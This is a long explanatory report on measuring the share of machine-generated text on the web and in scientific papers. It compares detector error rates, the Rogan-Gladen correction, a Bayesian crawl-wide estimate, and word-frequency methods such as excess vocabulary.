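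These misses matter for surveys because many people who imitate a style aren't trying to deceive anyone. A blogger may give an AI model five old posts so that the new one it writes sounds like them. Deliberate evasion also raises miss rates. When Jabarian and Imas passed their machine texts through software that disguises AI writing, GPTZero missed half or more in most genres, while Pangram still caught nearly all the longer passages. The sensitivity measured on plain AI text is therefore probably too high for real web pages, though nobody knows how common either practice is.

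### New models and old detectors

A detector's sensitivity can also drop when a new model comes out. Nakajima and Mizuno (2026), in *Large Language Model Turnover Undermines Screening for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Scientific Writing*, had 23 versions of OpenAI, Meta and Alibaba models rewrite 4,000 scientific abstracts from before ChatGPT. They trained detectors on different sets of versions, each time setting the cutoff to flag 1% of human abstracts.

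Detectors tested on the same model version they were trained on caught a median of 99.9% of the rewrites. Detectors trained only on earlier versions from the same company still caught more than 85% for 18 of the 20 versions that had predecessors. The exceptions were GPT-5, at 27%, and Meta's Muse-Glimmer, at 4%, whose vocabulary also differed the most from that of their predecessors. Detectors trained on the latest OpenAI models also failed on an older one, catching almost none of GPT-4's rewrites.

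A detector trained on all 23 versions still missed a third of Muse-Glimmer's rewrites. Flagging an abstract if any of 23 separate detectors fired caught nearly everything, but it also flagged 12% of the human abstracts. Pangram's commercial detector flagged only one of 5,000 human abstracts but missed most of the Muse-Glimmer rewrites. Pangram might do better on text that Muse-Glimmer wrote from scratch instead of rewriting from human abstracts.

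If many site owners switch to a model that a detector misses, the share of text it flags will level off or fall even as machine text increases. Graphite found such a plateau at about half of new articles. Missed models probably don't explain it, because Graphite's three detectors caught at least 95% of test articles by GPT-5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, though Graphite didn't test any other models.

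### Short texts, other languages and non-native writers

Short texts give a detector less information. In one set of tests, Binoculars missed 4% of machine texts 256 tokens long and 20% of those 128 tokens long (roughly 100 English words). Jabarian and Imas tested detectors on passages of under 50 words. Pangram flagged at most 2.5% of the human passages in any genre as machine-generated and caught most of the machine passages, except for news items by two of the models. Originality.ai returned no score for some passages. Commercial detectors may therefore be usable on short reviews and comments, but the evidence is limited because this test included only 160 human passages.

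In languages other than English, the usual risk is that a detector will miss machine text. Hans and colleagues found that Binoculars rarely flagged human writing in languages with little text on the web, but often classed machine text in those languages as human. They attribute this to the Falcon models, which write those languages poorly. Emi and Spero report that Pangram was right 98 to 99.9% of the time on reviews, Wikipedia articles and news in seven major languages, including Spanish and Chinese. That result may not hold for languages such as Urdu or Estonian.

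Concern that detectors misjudge non-native writers of English goes back to 2023, when Liang and colleagues ran seven detectors on 91 essays from the TOEFL, an English test for foreign students. *Computational Approaches to Understanding Large Language Model Impact on Writing* (2025) reports that the detectors flagged more than half of these essays as AI-generated but made almost no errors on essays by American eighth-graders. The false flags fell sharply when the researchers had ChatGPT enrich the TOEFL essays' vocabulary, apparently because the detectors had treated plain wording as a sign of machine writing.

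Later detectors wrongly flag far fewer essays by non-native English writers. Pangram flagged none of the 91 TOEFL essays, none of 3,907 essays by school pupils learning English, and 0.09% of 5,600 by students at Asian universities. Emi and Spero attribute the TOEFL result to the mix of texts in their training data. Binoculars correctly classified 99.67% of essays from a forum for English learners, and correcting the grammar made no difference. *The Misclassification of Autistic Writing as AI-Generated* (2026) reports that Turnitin, which sells detection software to universities, found a significant gap between native and non-native writers only in texts shorter than its 300-word minimum.

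Some open detectors are still very inaccurate. Park, Jeong and Kim (2026), in *Style as a Confound*, ran 13 of them on academic manuscripts that non-native speakers had sent to an editing company. On manuscripts from 2018 to 2022, false positive rates ranged from 0.0% for Binoculars to 100% for a method based on how highly a model ranks each word. The study has no native-speaker group, so these rates alone can't show whether the detectors are biased against non-native speakers. One detector flagged 93% of the manuscripts, but non-native English is probably not the cause, because an open detector of the same type flagged 95% of Jabarian and Imas's ordinary passages.

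Park and colleagues also compared each manuscript with the version that a professional human editor had corrected. Editing raised the false positive rate of one detector, Fast-DetectGPT, from 25% to 32% and lowered that of another, MAGE, from 17% to 8%. Both versions had the same author and content, so these detectors respond to editing as well as to who wrote the text.

### Classifying whole websites

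An unreliable detector can become more useful if it scores many pages from the same site. *DeGenTWeb* (He, Govindan and colleagues, 2026) applies this idea to find websites whose informational prose is mostly machine generated, with little human input. It uses Binoculars because that detector is open and inexpensive, and had the lowest false positive rate of the 15 tested.

For each site they extract the main text of its pages and keep a page only if it

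- is in English and has at least 200 tokens
- passes a set of rules that removes lists, repetitive text and other material that isn't normal prose
- shares no more than half of its content with other pages on the site.

They classify a site only if 15 pages remain. Binoculars scores each page, and they summarise the 15 scores by every tenth percentile from the 10th to the 90th. A simple classifier then uses these nine numbers to predict whether the site is mostly machine generated.

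To train and test the classifier, the researchers needed sites whose authorship they knew. They treated 10,000 sites from a 2014 crawl as human-written. To make machine-written versions of 1,172 of the 2014 sites, they had one of eight language models describe each page and write a new main text from the description, keeping the original menus and layout. In 90% of repeated trials, the classifier wrongly flagged no more than 0.12% of the human sites and missed no more than 1.5% of the machine-written ones. With only one page per site, those figures were 0.70% and 15.2%. With 15 pages but only the language filter, they were 1.7% and 13.7%, so the other filters matter about as much as the extra pages. The classifier also flagged no more than 0.61% of sites that a model had only polished. It wrongly flagged a site that hosts the Bible, which Binoculars' models have presumably memorised.

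The team then classified sites from Common Crawl and reports that 20.9% of those archived between January and July 2026 were mostly machine generated. This figure appears to cover 2,839 newly archived sites, not every site online in 2026, because the team dates each site by its earliest archived page in their sample. Among all 117,069 classified sites, which go back to 2020, the share was 7.3%. The share rose from 2.0% for sites that first appeared in the second half of 2022 to 25.0% for those from the first half of 2025, then dipped.

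Some older sites also seem to have switched to machine-generated text. The researchers found 34,172 sites with at least four pages from before ChatGPT's release and at least four from after it. On 14% of these sites, the newer pages had clearly more machine-like scores. When the researchers shuffled the dates at random, only about 1% of sites showed such a difference.

The dip after early 2025 may be a failure of the detector. In September 2026 the website company Wix overhauled its AI site builder. The researchers made 67 new sites with it, and their classifier recognised none of them as machine generated. The typical page had a Binoculars score of 0.97, close to the human average, compared with 0.86 for the Wix sites they had made in 2025. They also built seven sites with each of nine models released in 2026. The classifier missed every site by Kimi K3, Claude Opus 5.5 and three OpenAI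 models (GPT-5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6.1 Sol), and most of those by Claude Sonnet 5.5. It did better on MiniMax M2.5, GLM-5 and DeepSeek V3.2.

Pangram's commercial detector still worked on the new Wix sites. It correctly classified all 660 blog posts sampled from them and all 660 human pages from 2014. The researchers did not run it on the sites generated by the nine named models. They estimate that classifying 100,000 sites would cost over $100,000 with Pangram, compared with about $300 with Binoculars.

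He, Govindan and colleagues call their figures lower bounds because of these misses. This is reasonable for the sites they classified, where missed sites probably far outnumber false flags, but less certain for the web as a whole. Of the roughly 1.3 million sites they began with, only 9% had the 15 suitable pages needed to qualify. Content farms publish a lot of English prose, so they may be more likely to qualify than a small business with a three-page site. If so, the sample could overstate the machine-generated share of the whole web.

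### A limit on every detector

Newer models will be harder to detect if their writing moves closer to human writing. *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?* (Sadasivan et al., 2023) derives a mathematical limit on how well any detector can do, which depends on the total variation distance (TV) between human and machine text. TV is the largest gap, across all possible sets of texts, between the probability that a human text falls in the set and the probability that a machine text does. It is 0 if people and machines write identically and 1 if their texts never overlap.

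The texts that a detector flags are one such set, so its sensitivity can exceed its false positive rate by at most TV. If TV is 0.2, a detector that flags 1% of human texts can catch at most 21% of machine texts. Averaging this limit over all false positive rates from 0 to 1 gives a limit on the AUROC, which is the probability that a random machine text gets a higher score than a random human one:

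AUROC ≤ 1/2 + TV − TV²/2

At a TV of 0.2, the AUROC is at most 0.68, where 0.5 is a coin toss.

We can use the formula and measured AUROCs to find a minimum value for TV. In Jabarian and Imas's results for whole genres, Pangram's lowest AUROC was 0.998, which requires a TV of at least about 0.93, so human and machine passages hardly overlapped. On passages of under 50 words, its AUROC fell as low as 0.963, which requires a TV of at least about 0.73. TV could be even lower for single sentences or imitations of a particular author.

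Chakraborty and colleagues replied in *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection* (2023) that even very similar sources can be told apart with enough text from each. Suppose a test labels 60% of machine texts and 40% of human texts "machine", a gap of 0.2. On a single text, the test is right 60% of the time. If we know that 15 texts come from the same source, a majority vote of their labels is right about 79% of the time, and with 101 texts about 98%.

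This calculation assumes that the errors are independent, but pages on one site often share a template or subject that causes the detector to make the same error. It also needs several texts from one source, which a survey has for a website but not for an isolated comment. And it guarantees only that some test will work, which may not be the test a researcher has. On the new Wix sites, for example, combining 15 pages did not help Binoculars, because it gave nearly all of them human-like scores, while Pangram could classify single posts.

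### Reliance on one company

Most of the 2026 surveys of web pages use Pangram's detectors, including the three by Bestvater's, Visokay's and Dolezal's teams. If Pangram's training data lacks text from a popular model or some kind of human web page, all three surveys could share the resulting error. Similar figures from two of them are therefore weaker confirmation than similar figures from surveys that use unrelated detectors.

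Graphite's survey is a useful check because it ran Pangram, GPTZero and Copyleaks on the same articles. All three showed the same trend, although GPTZero missed 0.1% of test articles by Gemini 3.1 Pro, Pangram 3.5% and Copyleaks 4.9%. Graphite's estimates were on average 3.3 percentage points lower than in its earlier study, which used a single detector. That difference would not change the overall conclusion about new articles.

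Using detectors from several companies can still leave errors that the detectors share. In Epoch AI's test, all three commercial detectors missed about a quarter of the scientific imitations, and averaging their verdicts would have left most of that error. Finding shared errors requires texts whose authorship is already known, because comparing detectors with each other shows only where they disagree.

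## Correcting the flagged share for detector errors

Researchers can test a detector on text whose authorship they know. They can estimate its false positive rate (FPR) from web pages that predate capable language models, and its sensitivity from texts that a model wrote for the test. With both rates, they can convert a flagged share into an estimate of prevalence, using a formula that Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published in 1978 for medical screening tests.

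### The Rogan-Gladen formula

Every flagged page is either a machine-generated page that the detector caught or a human page that it wrongly flagged. If *p* is the prevalence, the caught pages make up *p* × sensitivity of the sample and the wrongly flagged pages make up (1 − *p*) × FPR. So

flagged share = *p* × sensitivity + (1 − *p*) × FPR

Moving the FPR to the left and collecting the terms in *p* gives

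flagged share − FPR = *p* × (sensitivity − FPR)

and therefore

*p* = (flagged share − FPR) / (sensitivity − FPR)

Suppose a detector flags 25% of pages, with an FPR of 4.5% and a sensitivity of 72.5%. The estimated machine-generated share is (0.25 − 0.045) / (0.725 − 0.045), or about 30%. To check this, take 1,000 pages, of which about 301 are machine generated. The detector catches about 219 of those and wrongly flags about 31 of the 699 human pages, for a total of 250 flagged pages, or 25%.

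If the sensitivity is 89.9% instead, the same flagged share gives 0.205 / 0.854, or 24%. Both sensitivities were measured for the same detector, the open Pangram model, and they differ because the result depends on which test texts researchers count.

At the lower sensitivity, the two kinds of error cancel when the true prevalence is 14%. The flagged share is too high below that prevalence and too low above it, so an uncorrected survey understates growth. As prevalence rises from zero to 30%, the flagged share rises only from 4.5% to 25%.

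### Uncertainty in the error rates

Researchers only ever have estimates of the two error rates. Edwards, Zivich and colleagues (2026), in *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification*, give the variance of the corrected figure when a survey has *n* pages and the rates come from *m* machine texts and *r* human texts. With *f* for the flagged share, *s* for the sensitivity and *e* for the FPR, it is

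Var(*p*) = [ *f*(1 − *f*)/*n* + *p*² *s*(1 − *s*)/*m* + (1 − *p*)² *e*(1 − *e*)/*r* ] / (*s* − *e*)²

The three terms in the brackets are the uncertainty from the survey, from the sensitivity and from the FPR. In the 25% example, a survey of 10,000 pages with exactly known error rates would have a 95% interval of about 1.2 percentage points either side of 30%. If the sensitivity were estimated from 500 machine texts and the FPR from 1,000 human texts, the interval would be twice as wide. Because the formula divides by (*s* − *e*)², a weak detector magnifies all three terms, and the formula is undefined if the sensitivity equals the FPR.

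The correction is least reliable when few pages are machine generated, because most flags are then errors. If the true prevalence is 1%, the detector in the example flags 5.2% of pages. Overestimating the FPR by half a point, at 5%, gives an estimated prevalence of 0.3%, and using an FPR of 5.5% gives −0.5%. When the detector flags 25% of pages, the same half-point error lowers the estimate only from 30.1% to 29.6%.

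Edwards and colleagues give a medical example of this problem. In an East African health study, 12 of 225 pregnant participants (5.3%) tested positive for HIV on a rapid test. The FPR came from a separate study with only 32 uninfected people, one of whom tested positive. The corrected prevalence was 2.4% with a standard error of 3.7 points, so a conventional 95% interval would run from below zero to nearly 10%. About four-fifths of the variance came from the small number of uninfected people in the separate study.

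Many published intervals leave out uncertainty in the error rates. *Comparison of Bayesian and frequentist methods for prevalence estimation under misclassification* considers four methods, three of which treat the error rates as known. The fourth, Rogan and Gladen's own, allows for the uncertainty but relies on a normal approximation and is known to perform poorly.

The variance formula also covers only chance variation in the test samples. It doesn't account for differences between the test texts and the surveyed pages, which are usually the bigger problem in web surveys.

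### Measuring the false positive rate

The best source for the false positive rate (FPR) is the archive that the survey samples. Visokay and colleagues used 30 Common Crawl crawls from January 2019 to the end of 2021 as a control and counted every flag in them as an error. These old pages have the same kinds of menus, product listings and odd formatting as new ones, which a benchmark of clean essays and news stories lacks.

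Any text from early language models on those pages counts as human, which raises the FPR and lowers the final estimate. To see how much there was, Visokay and colleagues ran the newer commercial detector Pangram 4 on 20,100 of the control pages. The open model had flagged 1,593 of them. Pangram 4 flagged two, both different pages. The open model's flags on these pages look like mistakes, although the two detectors come from the same company and could miss the same machine-generated text.

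Applying an average FPR to every group can badly distort comparisons between them. Elazar and Antoniak (2026), in *LLM-Generated or Human-Written?*, measured machine-generated text in computer science papers on the preprint server arXiv. One of their methods, which estimates the share from word frequencies, gave 13.1% for review papers from 2020 to 2022 and 1.9% for other papers from those years. They used these figures as each group's FPR in the Rogan-Gladen formula and got corrected shares of 21.4% and 14.0% for 2023 to 2025. If the method caught all machine text, the uncorrected shares would have been about 32% and 16%, more than doubling the apparent gap.

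Error rates on web pages vary in the same way. On English-only control pages, the open Pangram model flagged 5.2% of .com pages and 2.2% of .edu pages. Binoculars, the detector based on how predictable a text is, flagged 3.0% of .com pages and 4.9% of .edu pages. The open Pangram model also made more errors on long pages, while Binoculars made more on short ones.

Pages that mix English with another language are the most extreme case. The open Pangram model flagged 28.5% of these bilingual pages in the control period, compared with 2.8% for Binoculars. Suppose 20% of bilingual pages are now machine generated and Pangram catches 72.5% of them. It would flag 37% of bilingual pages, and three in five of those flags would be wrong. A researcher who corrected the 37% with the English-only FPR of 4.5% would conclude that 48% of the pages were machine generated.

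### Measuring sensitivity

Sensitivity is harder to measure because nobody has a large set of recent web pages known to be machine generated. Visokay and colleagues used benchmarks instead and found that the open Pangram model caught 89.9% of the fully generated English texts in them. But some of these texts came from the EditLens collection, and Pangram had trained the model on another part of that collection. Without the EditLens texts, the figure fell to 72.5%.

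The remaining text came mostly from models from around 2023. Newer models may be harder to detect, in which case the true sensitivity is below 72.5% and the corrected prevalence is too low. But the EditLens training texts came from later models, including GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4, so the detector may recognise recent writing better than the older benchmark texts, in which case the corrected prevalence is too high. Its sensitivity on English collections outside its training data ranged from 66% to 100%. In the earlier example, with 25% of pages flagged, a sensitivity of 66% gives a prevalence of 33%, and a sensitivity of 100% gives 21%.

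The open model caught only 36.3% of the non-English machine texts. Pangram 4 caught 70.8% of the same texts, so the low rate is mainly due to the open model. This benchmark covers eight non-English languages, but not Spanish, French or Japanese. Over half of the non-English pages in the survey are in languages that none of the test sets include.

A low sensitivity requires a large correction. If the open model flags 8% of non-English pages and almost never flags human text, a sensitivity of 36.3% implies a prevalence of 22%. If the real sensitivity on web pages is 55%, the prevalence is under 15%.

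### A corrected estimate for the whole crawl

In October 2026, Visokay and colleagues published the most thorough correction so far. They analysed 5,118,347 pages from 505,974 domains in 71 Common Crawl crawls, from January 2019 to August 2026. They scored every page with the open Pangram model and also scored the pages containing English with Binoculars.

They divided the pages by language, length, domain ending (such as .com) and how well other sites link to the page's domain. This gave 394 groups. Using the Rogan-Gladen formula separately in each group would produce wild results, some of them negative, because many groups are small. They used a hierarchical model instead, in which groups that share a characteristic also share information. For each group at each date, the prevalence θ follows

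log-odds(θ) = baseline + language + length + domain ending + link position + time

where the log-odds is log(θ/(1 − θ)) and each term on the right is an amount that the model estimates. A rare group such as short bilingual .gov pages can then draw on what the data show about short pages, bilingual pages and .gov pages in general. A similar equation gives each detector's FPR in each group.

The core equation links θ to the flags. For an English page, the probability that both detectors flag it is

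P(both flag) = θ × *s*₁ × *s*₂ + (1 − θ) × *e*₁ × *e*₂

where *s*₁ and *s*₂ are the two sensitivities and *e*₁ and *e*₂ the two FPRs. There are matching equations for pages that only one detector flags and for pages that neither does. With a single detector, the equation reduces to the one behind the Rogan-Gladen formula. Multiplying the rates assumes that, among pages with the same kind of author, one detector's result says nothing about the other's.

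Visokay and colleagues use a Bayesian model. They start with a plausible range for each unknown, then jointly narrow the ranges using the control pages, the benchmarks and the later crawls. The final interval therefore includes uncertainty about the detectors. They also let every error rate shift once after 2021, because both the web and the language models have changed.

The last step is poststratification, which means reweighting the groups to match the full crawl. The sample needs this because it deliberately includes too many well-linked sites. Each group's estimate counts in proportion to the number of pages that the group has in the crawl. The published figures by language show how the weights work:

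| Language of page | Share of pages | Estimated prevalence, August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| English only | 35.9% | 32.8% |
| No English | 37.3% | 17.0% |
| English and another language | 25.0% | 20.2% |
| Not recorded | 1.7% | 27.8% |

Multiplying across each row and adding the results gives the headline estimate of 23.6%, with a 95% interval of 22.9% to 24.4%. This estimate covers pages that are fully AI generated or AI edited and have at least 500 characters of main text. The share rose by 4.6 percentage points a year between February 2023 and January 2025, and by 8.1 points after that.

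The estimate was 29.5% for .com, 20.4% for .net, 14.6% for .org, 6.1% for .edu and 5.8% for .gov. Some of the difference could come from other differences between the domains, such as .com having more English pages. Visokay and colleagues therefore calculated what the shares would be if every domain ending had the same mix of languages, lengths and link positions. The gap between .com and .gov narrowed only from 23.6 to 18.9 percentage points. The adjusted .gov figure relies heavily on the model's predictions, because .gov has no pages for many combinations of language, length and link position.

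Prevalence was 30.2% among pages with at least 300 words, twice that among pages with fewer than 150. This comparison is weaker because the model assumes that the detectors are equally sensitive at every length. If they miss a larger share of machine-generated text on short pages, as detectors generally do, the real gap is smaller.

### How far to trust the 24%

Binoculars, the second detector, adds almost nothing on real web pages. It caught 34 to 73% of the machine text in the benchmarks, but in recent crawls it flagged only 8 to 13% of the pages that the open Pangram model had flagged. Binoculars misses nearly all the machine text on today's web if Pangram's flags are mostly right. But if Binoculars works as well as it did on the benchmarks, most of Pangram's flags are wrong and the true prevalence is far lower than the share Pangram flagged.

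The fitted model gives more weight to Pangram than to Binoculars. It estimates Binoculars' sensitivity in the control period at 4.6%, close to its false positive rate, and Visokay and colleagues themselves call the detector "close to uninformative". They are probably right to discount it, since He, Govindan and colleagues found that Binoculars detected none of their sites made with Wix's new AI builder. But the result then depends on one detector and its assumed error rates.

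The sensitivity in the fitted model is also much higher than the benchmark figure of 72.5%. Visokay and colleagues report each detector's sensitivity minus its FPR in every group. For the open Pangram model on pages with English, this difference reaches 0.97. Because they assume a single sensitivity for all those pages, that sensitivity must be at least 97%. The shift after 2021 lowers it to about 93%.

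The 32.8% estimate assumes a sensitivity even higher than the 89.9% the researchers had rejected as inflated. If the detector catches only 72.5% of machine-generated English pages, the same flags imply a prevalence of about 43%. Nobody has labelled the web pages, so they can't be used to check which sensitivity is right.

A changing FPR could push the estimate the other way. When a detector flags more pages each year, the amount of machine text may be growing, or the detector may be wrongly flagging more human text. New page templates could cause such errors, as could people picking up phrases from chatbots. Visokay and colleagues allow the FPR to change only once. In a smaller trial they let it drift gradually, and the latest estimate fell to between 9% and 22%, depending on how much drift they allowed. Both versions fitted the data about equally well.

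Some of the increase is certainly real. Bestvater and colleagues ran the commercial detector Pangram 3.3 on pages from seven crawls, and it flagged very few pages from before ChatGPT's release and a growing share afterwards. But the drift trial shows that the interval of 22.9% to 24.4% greatly understates the uncertainty. The interval is valid only if the FPR changed once and then stayed constant.

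The estimate is more stable under smaller changes to the model, of which Visokay and colleagues tried 16. Every version that included a time trend and let the error rates shift gave a figure between 22.3% and 24.2%. Without the shift, the figure was 27.7%, but that version fitted the data much worse. Estimates for pages with no English varied more, from 13.3% to 18.4% in the versions with both a trend and a shift. English-only pages had the higher share in every version, though the size of the gap is less certain.

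Two further problems probably matter less. First, the model assumes that the two detectors make errors independently. This held on human pages, where both detectors flagged the same 5,278 of about 1.77 million control pages, against 5,422 expected if their errors were independent. But they tended to miss the same machine texts, with a correlation of 0.27 on the largest English benchmark. The model treats a page that both miss as especially likely to be human, so it slightly underestimates the prevalence. Second, the model ignores the resemblance between pages on the same site. It counts ten pages from one content farm as ten separate pieces of evidence, which makes the interval too narrow.

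The .gov and .edu estimates need extra caution because they are close to the detector's false positive rate. The model lets that rate change after 2021 by language but not by domain ending. If government sites alone adopted a template that triggers the detector, the model would count the extra flags as machine text.

### Why the Pew figure is lower

The Pew survey by Bestvater and colleagues used the same archive and the same open Pangram model, but flagged only 10% of English pages in July 2026. Visokay and colleagues' estimates for 2026 are about three times as high as Pew's flagged shares on .com and .org, and roughly six to eight times as high on .edu and .gov. The surveys differed before ChatGPT too:

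| Domain ending | Pew, flagged 2021–22 | Visokay and colleagues, flagged 2019–21 | Pew, flagged early 2026 | Visokay and colleagues, estimated August 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| .com | 1.1% | 5.2% | 9.4% | 29.5% |
| .org | 0.8% | 4.1% | 4.6% | 14.6% |
| .edu | 0.5% | 2.2% | 1.0% | 6.1% |
| .gov | 0.3% | 3.4% | 0.8% | 5.8% |

(The last column covers all languages and the others only English. The Pew figures for .gov rest on about five flagged pages in each period.)

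The comparison partly depends on what counts as an English page. Visokay and colleagues' 32.8% is for pages written only in English. Including bilingual pages lowers their estimate to about 28%, which is the fairer figure to compare with the 10% if the Pew sample also included them. The one-month difference in dates accounts for less than one percentage point of the gap.

Correcting for detector errors explains little of the difference between the two surveys. Pew reports an uncorrected flagged share of 10%. The Rogan-Gladen formula corrects this to 12.6%, assuming a sensitivity of 72.5% and a false positive rate of 1%, the rate at which the detector flagged pages from before ChatGPT. If the sensitivity is instead 93%, as the other survey's model implies, the corrected share is 9.8%.

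Weighting shouldn't explain much either. Pew gave every page in the crawl an equal chance of selection. Visokay and colleagues sampled unevenly, then weighted the results back to the full crawl. If they counted the pages in each group accurately, both samples represent the same mix of sites.

Which pages are counted probably matters more. Excluding pages with too little main text, as Visokay and colleagues did, could raise Pew's 10% to about 17%. Correcting that figure for detector errors gives between 17% and 22%, depending on the detector's sensitivity. At least 6 points of the gap would remain.

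Two possible explanations remain for the difference in shares: Pew left menus and footers in the text, and the teams used different cutoffs for flagging a page. If Visokay and colleagues used the lower cutoff, they would flag more pages of both machine and human text, which would fit their higher shares in both periods.

To reconcile the surveys, Visokay and colleagues estimate that their detector would flag 13 to 19% of English pages if they included short pages and skipped text extraction. Pew's 10% is below this range, although they say the range "brackets" it. The range combines the effects of including short pages and skipping extraction, so the contribution of each is still unknown. Neither team has tested the effect of the cutoff.

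Scoring one set of pages with both cutoffs, and with and without the menus, would separate these effects. Running Pangram 4 on the August 2026 pages would also help. It flagged only two of 20,100 control pages, so its flagged share would need almost no correction for false positives. Visokay and colleagues used it only on the control pages and the benchmarks.

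## Estimating the share from word frequencies

Language models use some words much more often than people do. The word "delve" on one page is weak evidence about who wrote it, but if the word becomes many times more common across a million documents within two years, models have probably written or edited some of them. Researchers can use such changes to estimate the machine-generated share of a whole collection without classifying any single document. Most of these studies use scientific papers, which have long, well-kept records from before ChatGPT.

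### Fitting a mixture of human and machine text

Suppose a word appears in 1% of human texts and 10% of machine texts. If a fraction α of a collection is machine generated, the share of its texts that contain the word should be

(1 − α) × 1% + α × 10%

If the word appears in 2.8% of the texts, then α = (2.8 − 1) / (10 − 1), or 20%. In a collection of 1,000 texts, the word would appear in 8 of the 800 human texts and 20 of the 200 machine texts, for a total of 28.

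This is the Rogan-Gladen formula again, with the word as a detector that has a 1% false positive rate and 10% sensitivity. A detector that weak is useless on a single text and gives a usable average only over a large collection. Even with 10,000 texts and exactly known rates, the 95% interval in this example extends about 3.6 percentage points either side of 20%.

Using many words at once makes the estimate more precise. Liang, Izzo and colleagues (2024), in *Monitoring AI-Modified Content at Scale*, use every adjective except technical terms. They start with human texts from before ChatGPT and have a model write counterparts, giving it the instructions that the human writers had. For each adjective *t*, they then count the share of human texts, *p*(*t*), and of machine texts, *q*(*t*), that contain it. The probability that human writing would produce a text *x* with its particular set of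 adjectives is

*P*(*x*) = Π *p*(*t*) × Π (1 − *p*(*t*))

where the first product covers the adjectives in the text and the second covers those missing from it. *Q*(*x*) is the same calculation with the machine rates. The estimate is the α that makes the whole collection most probable, which means maximising

Σᵢ log[(1 − α)*P*(*x*ᵢ) + α*Q*(*x*ᵢ)]

With a single word, this gives the same 20% as before. With two such words, a text that contains both is 100 times as probable under *Q* as under *P*, while a text with only one is about nine times as probable, so two favoured words together are much stronger evidence than one. The formula makes the simplifying assumption that words occur independently. Liang and colleagues apply it to sentences, so their α is a share of sentences, not of documents.

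In tests on mixtures of human and machine peer reviews from AI conferences, with known proportions of each, the method's estimates were within 1.8 percentage points of the true share for two conferences and 2.4 for a third. On real reviews, the estimated share for the ICLR conference rose from 1.6% before ChatGPT to 10.6% for the 2024 meeting. The estimate reached 16.9% for EMNLP, a language-technology conference, but reviews for Nature's journals showed no significant rise. Having ChatGPT correct only typos and grammar barely changed the estimate, whereas reviews that a model had expanded from a person's outline were counted almost entirely as machine generated. The method therefore detects heavy AI editing as well as fully generated text.

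*Quantifying large language model usage in scientific papers* (Liang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), a larger study by many of the same researchers, covers 1.12 million papers up to September 2024. They fitted the word rates on papers from 2020 and tested them on mixtures made from 2022 papers, with errors below 3.5 percentage points. They estimated that by September 2024 models had substantially modified 22.5% of sentences in computer science abstracts and 7.7% in mathematics abstracts. The method gave between 2.4% and 3.4% in the fields they list for November 2022, just before ChatGPT's release, so a few percentage points of the later figures are probably error.

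### Measuring excess vocabulary

The mixture method depends on the machine texts that researchers generate for comparison. In *Delving into LLM-assisted writing in biomedical publications through excess vocabulary*, Kobak, González-Márquez and colleagues (2025) avoid this dependence by looking only at published text. The idea comes from studies of excess deaths in the COVID-19 pandemic, which compared actual deaths with the number expected from earlier years.

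Kobak and colleagues counted the words in 15.1 million biomedical abstracts from 2010 to 2024. For each word, they projected its trend from 2021 to 2022 forward to 2024 and compared the projection with the word's actual frequency. If a word was already declining, they assumed it would hold steady, which keeps the estimated excess low. "Delves" appeared in 28 times as many abstracts as projected. "Potential" was already much more common, and the share of abstracts containing it was 5.2 percentage points above the projection.

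New research topics also change vocabulary, but they mostly add nouns. Nearly all the excess words in 2021 were about COVID, such as "respiratory" and "remdesivir". In 2024, nearly all were stylistic, and two-thirds of the 379 style words were verbs. A new disease or technique would not explain why scientists in every field use "showcasing" more often.

The excess gives only a lower bound on the share of texts that a model wrote or edited. If *h* is the word's frequency in human texts, *m* its frequency in machine texts and *o* its observed frequency, then

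*o* − *h* = α(*m* − *h*)

Since *m* − *h* can't be more than 1, the excess can't be more than α, and it is usually far smaller. In the earlier example, the true share is 20%, but the excess is only 2.8% − 1% = 1.8%, because most machine texts don't contain the word and a few would have contained it even if a person had written them.

Counting abstracts that contain any word from a list raises the bound, because more machine texts will include at least one. Kobak and colleagues tried a list of 291 rarer words and a list of ten common ones, including "crucial", "insights" and "notably". The lists share no words but gave similar bounds, 13.6% and 13.4%. The published figure is their average, at least 13.5% of abstracts from 2024.

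### From a lower bound to an estimate

In August 2026, three researchers, two of whom had worked on that study, published a way to turn the bound into an estimate. Holzwarth, González-Márquez and Kobak (2026), in *Most biomedical publications show signs of LLM-assisted writing*, start from the fact that a word can appear in at most 100% of machine texts. Setting *m* to 1 gives

α ≥ (*o* − *h*) / (1 − *h*)

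In December 2025, "these" appeared in 50% of abstracts in PubMed Central, a free archive of biomedical papers. Extrapolating the 2018 to 2022 trend gives 33%. The simple excess is 17 points, but the new formula puts the share of abstracts that a model has worked on at 0.17 / 0.67, or at least 25%. If the list of words is long enough, nearly every text that a model has worked on will contain one of them, so *m* is close to 1 and the bound is close to the true share.

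Holzwarth and colleagues estimate that 89% of the papers from December 2025 show signs of AI writing or editing, up from 19% across 2023. For abstracts alone, the December figure is 68%. A paper counts if a model worked on any part of it, and the typical paper runs to about 5,000 words, so the 89% measures how many papers involve AI writing, not how much of the text models wrote. In random passages of 255 words, the estimate was 68% for discussion sections and 32% for methods sections.

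Surveys of researchers make such a high number more believable. Holzwarth and colleagues cite a mid-2025 survey by the publisher Wiley, in which over 70% of respondents used language models for help with writing. Most papers also have several authors, and only one of them needs to use a chatbot.

In simulations with 100,000 texts, the new estimate was always within two percentage points of the true share. But the simulations assume that human word use stays the same, and the real estimates are very sensitive to that assumption. To compare countries, the researchers used a fixed list of 251 words. The share of papers containing at least one of them rose from 83% in 2022 to 95% in 2025, and from this they estimated that models had helped with 68% of papers. That estimate implies that about 84% of papers would have contained a listed word without any help from models. If human use had risen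 to 90%, the same formula would give 50%.

### A word count and a detector on the same papers

Elazar and Antoniak ran both the mixture method and Pangram's commercial detector on titles and abstracts from arXiv. These are their estimates for computer science, with the word-frequency figures corrected for false positives:

| | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Review papers, word frequencies | 12.9% | 24.0% | 28.2% |
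| Review papers, Pangram | 7.4% | 9.1% | 43.3% |
| Other papers, word frequencies | 6.2% | 17.0% | 18.9% |
| Other papers, Pangram | 2.7% | 6.3% | 23.3% |

(The 2024 percentages come from dividing the study's estimated numbers of AI papers by its totals. For Pangram, the same division gives lower figures than the study's text in the other years, including 18.9% instead of 23.3% for other papers in 2025.)

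Both methods show a large increase, but at different times. The word-frequency estimate for ordinary papers nearly tripled between 2023 and 2024 and then hardly moved. Pangram's figure at least tripled between 2024 and 2025. The Pangram figures for review papers are very uncertain, because Elazar and Antoniak ran the detector on only 100 papers a month, and fewer than ten of those would be reviews.

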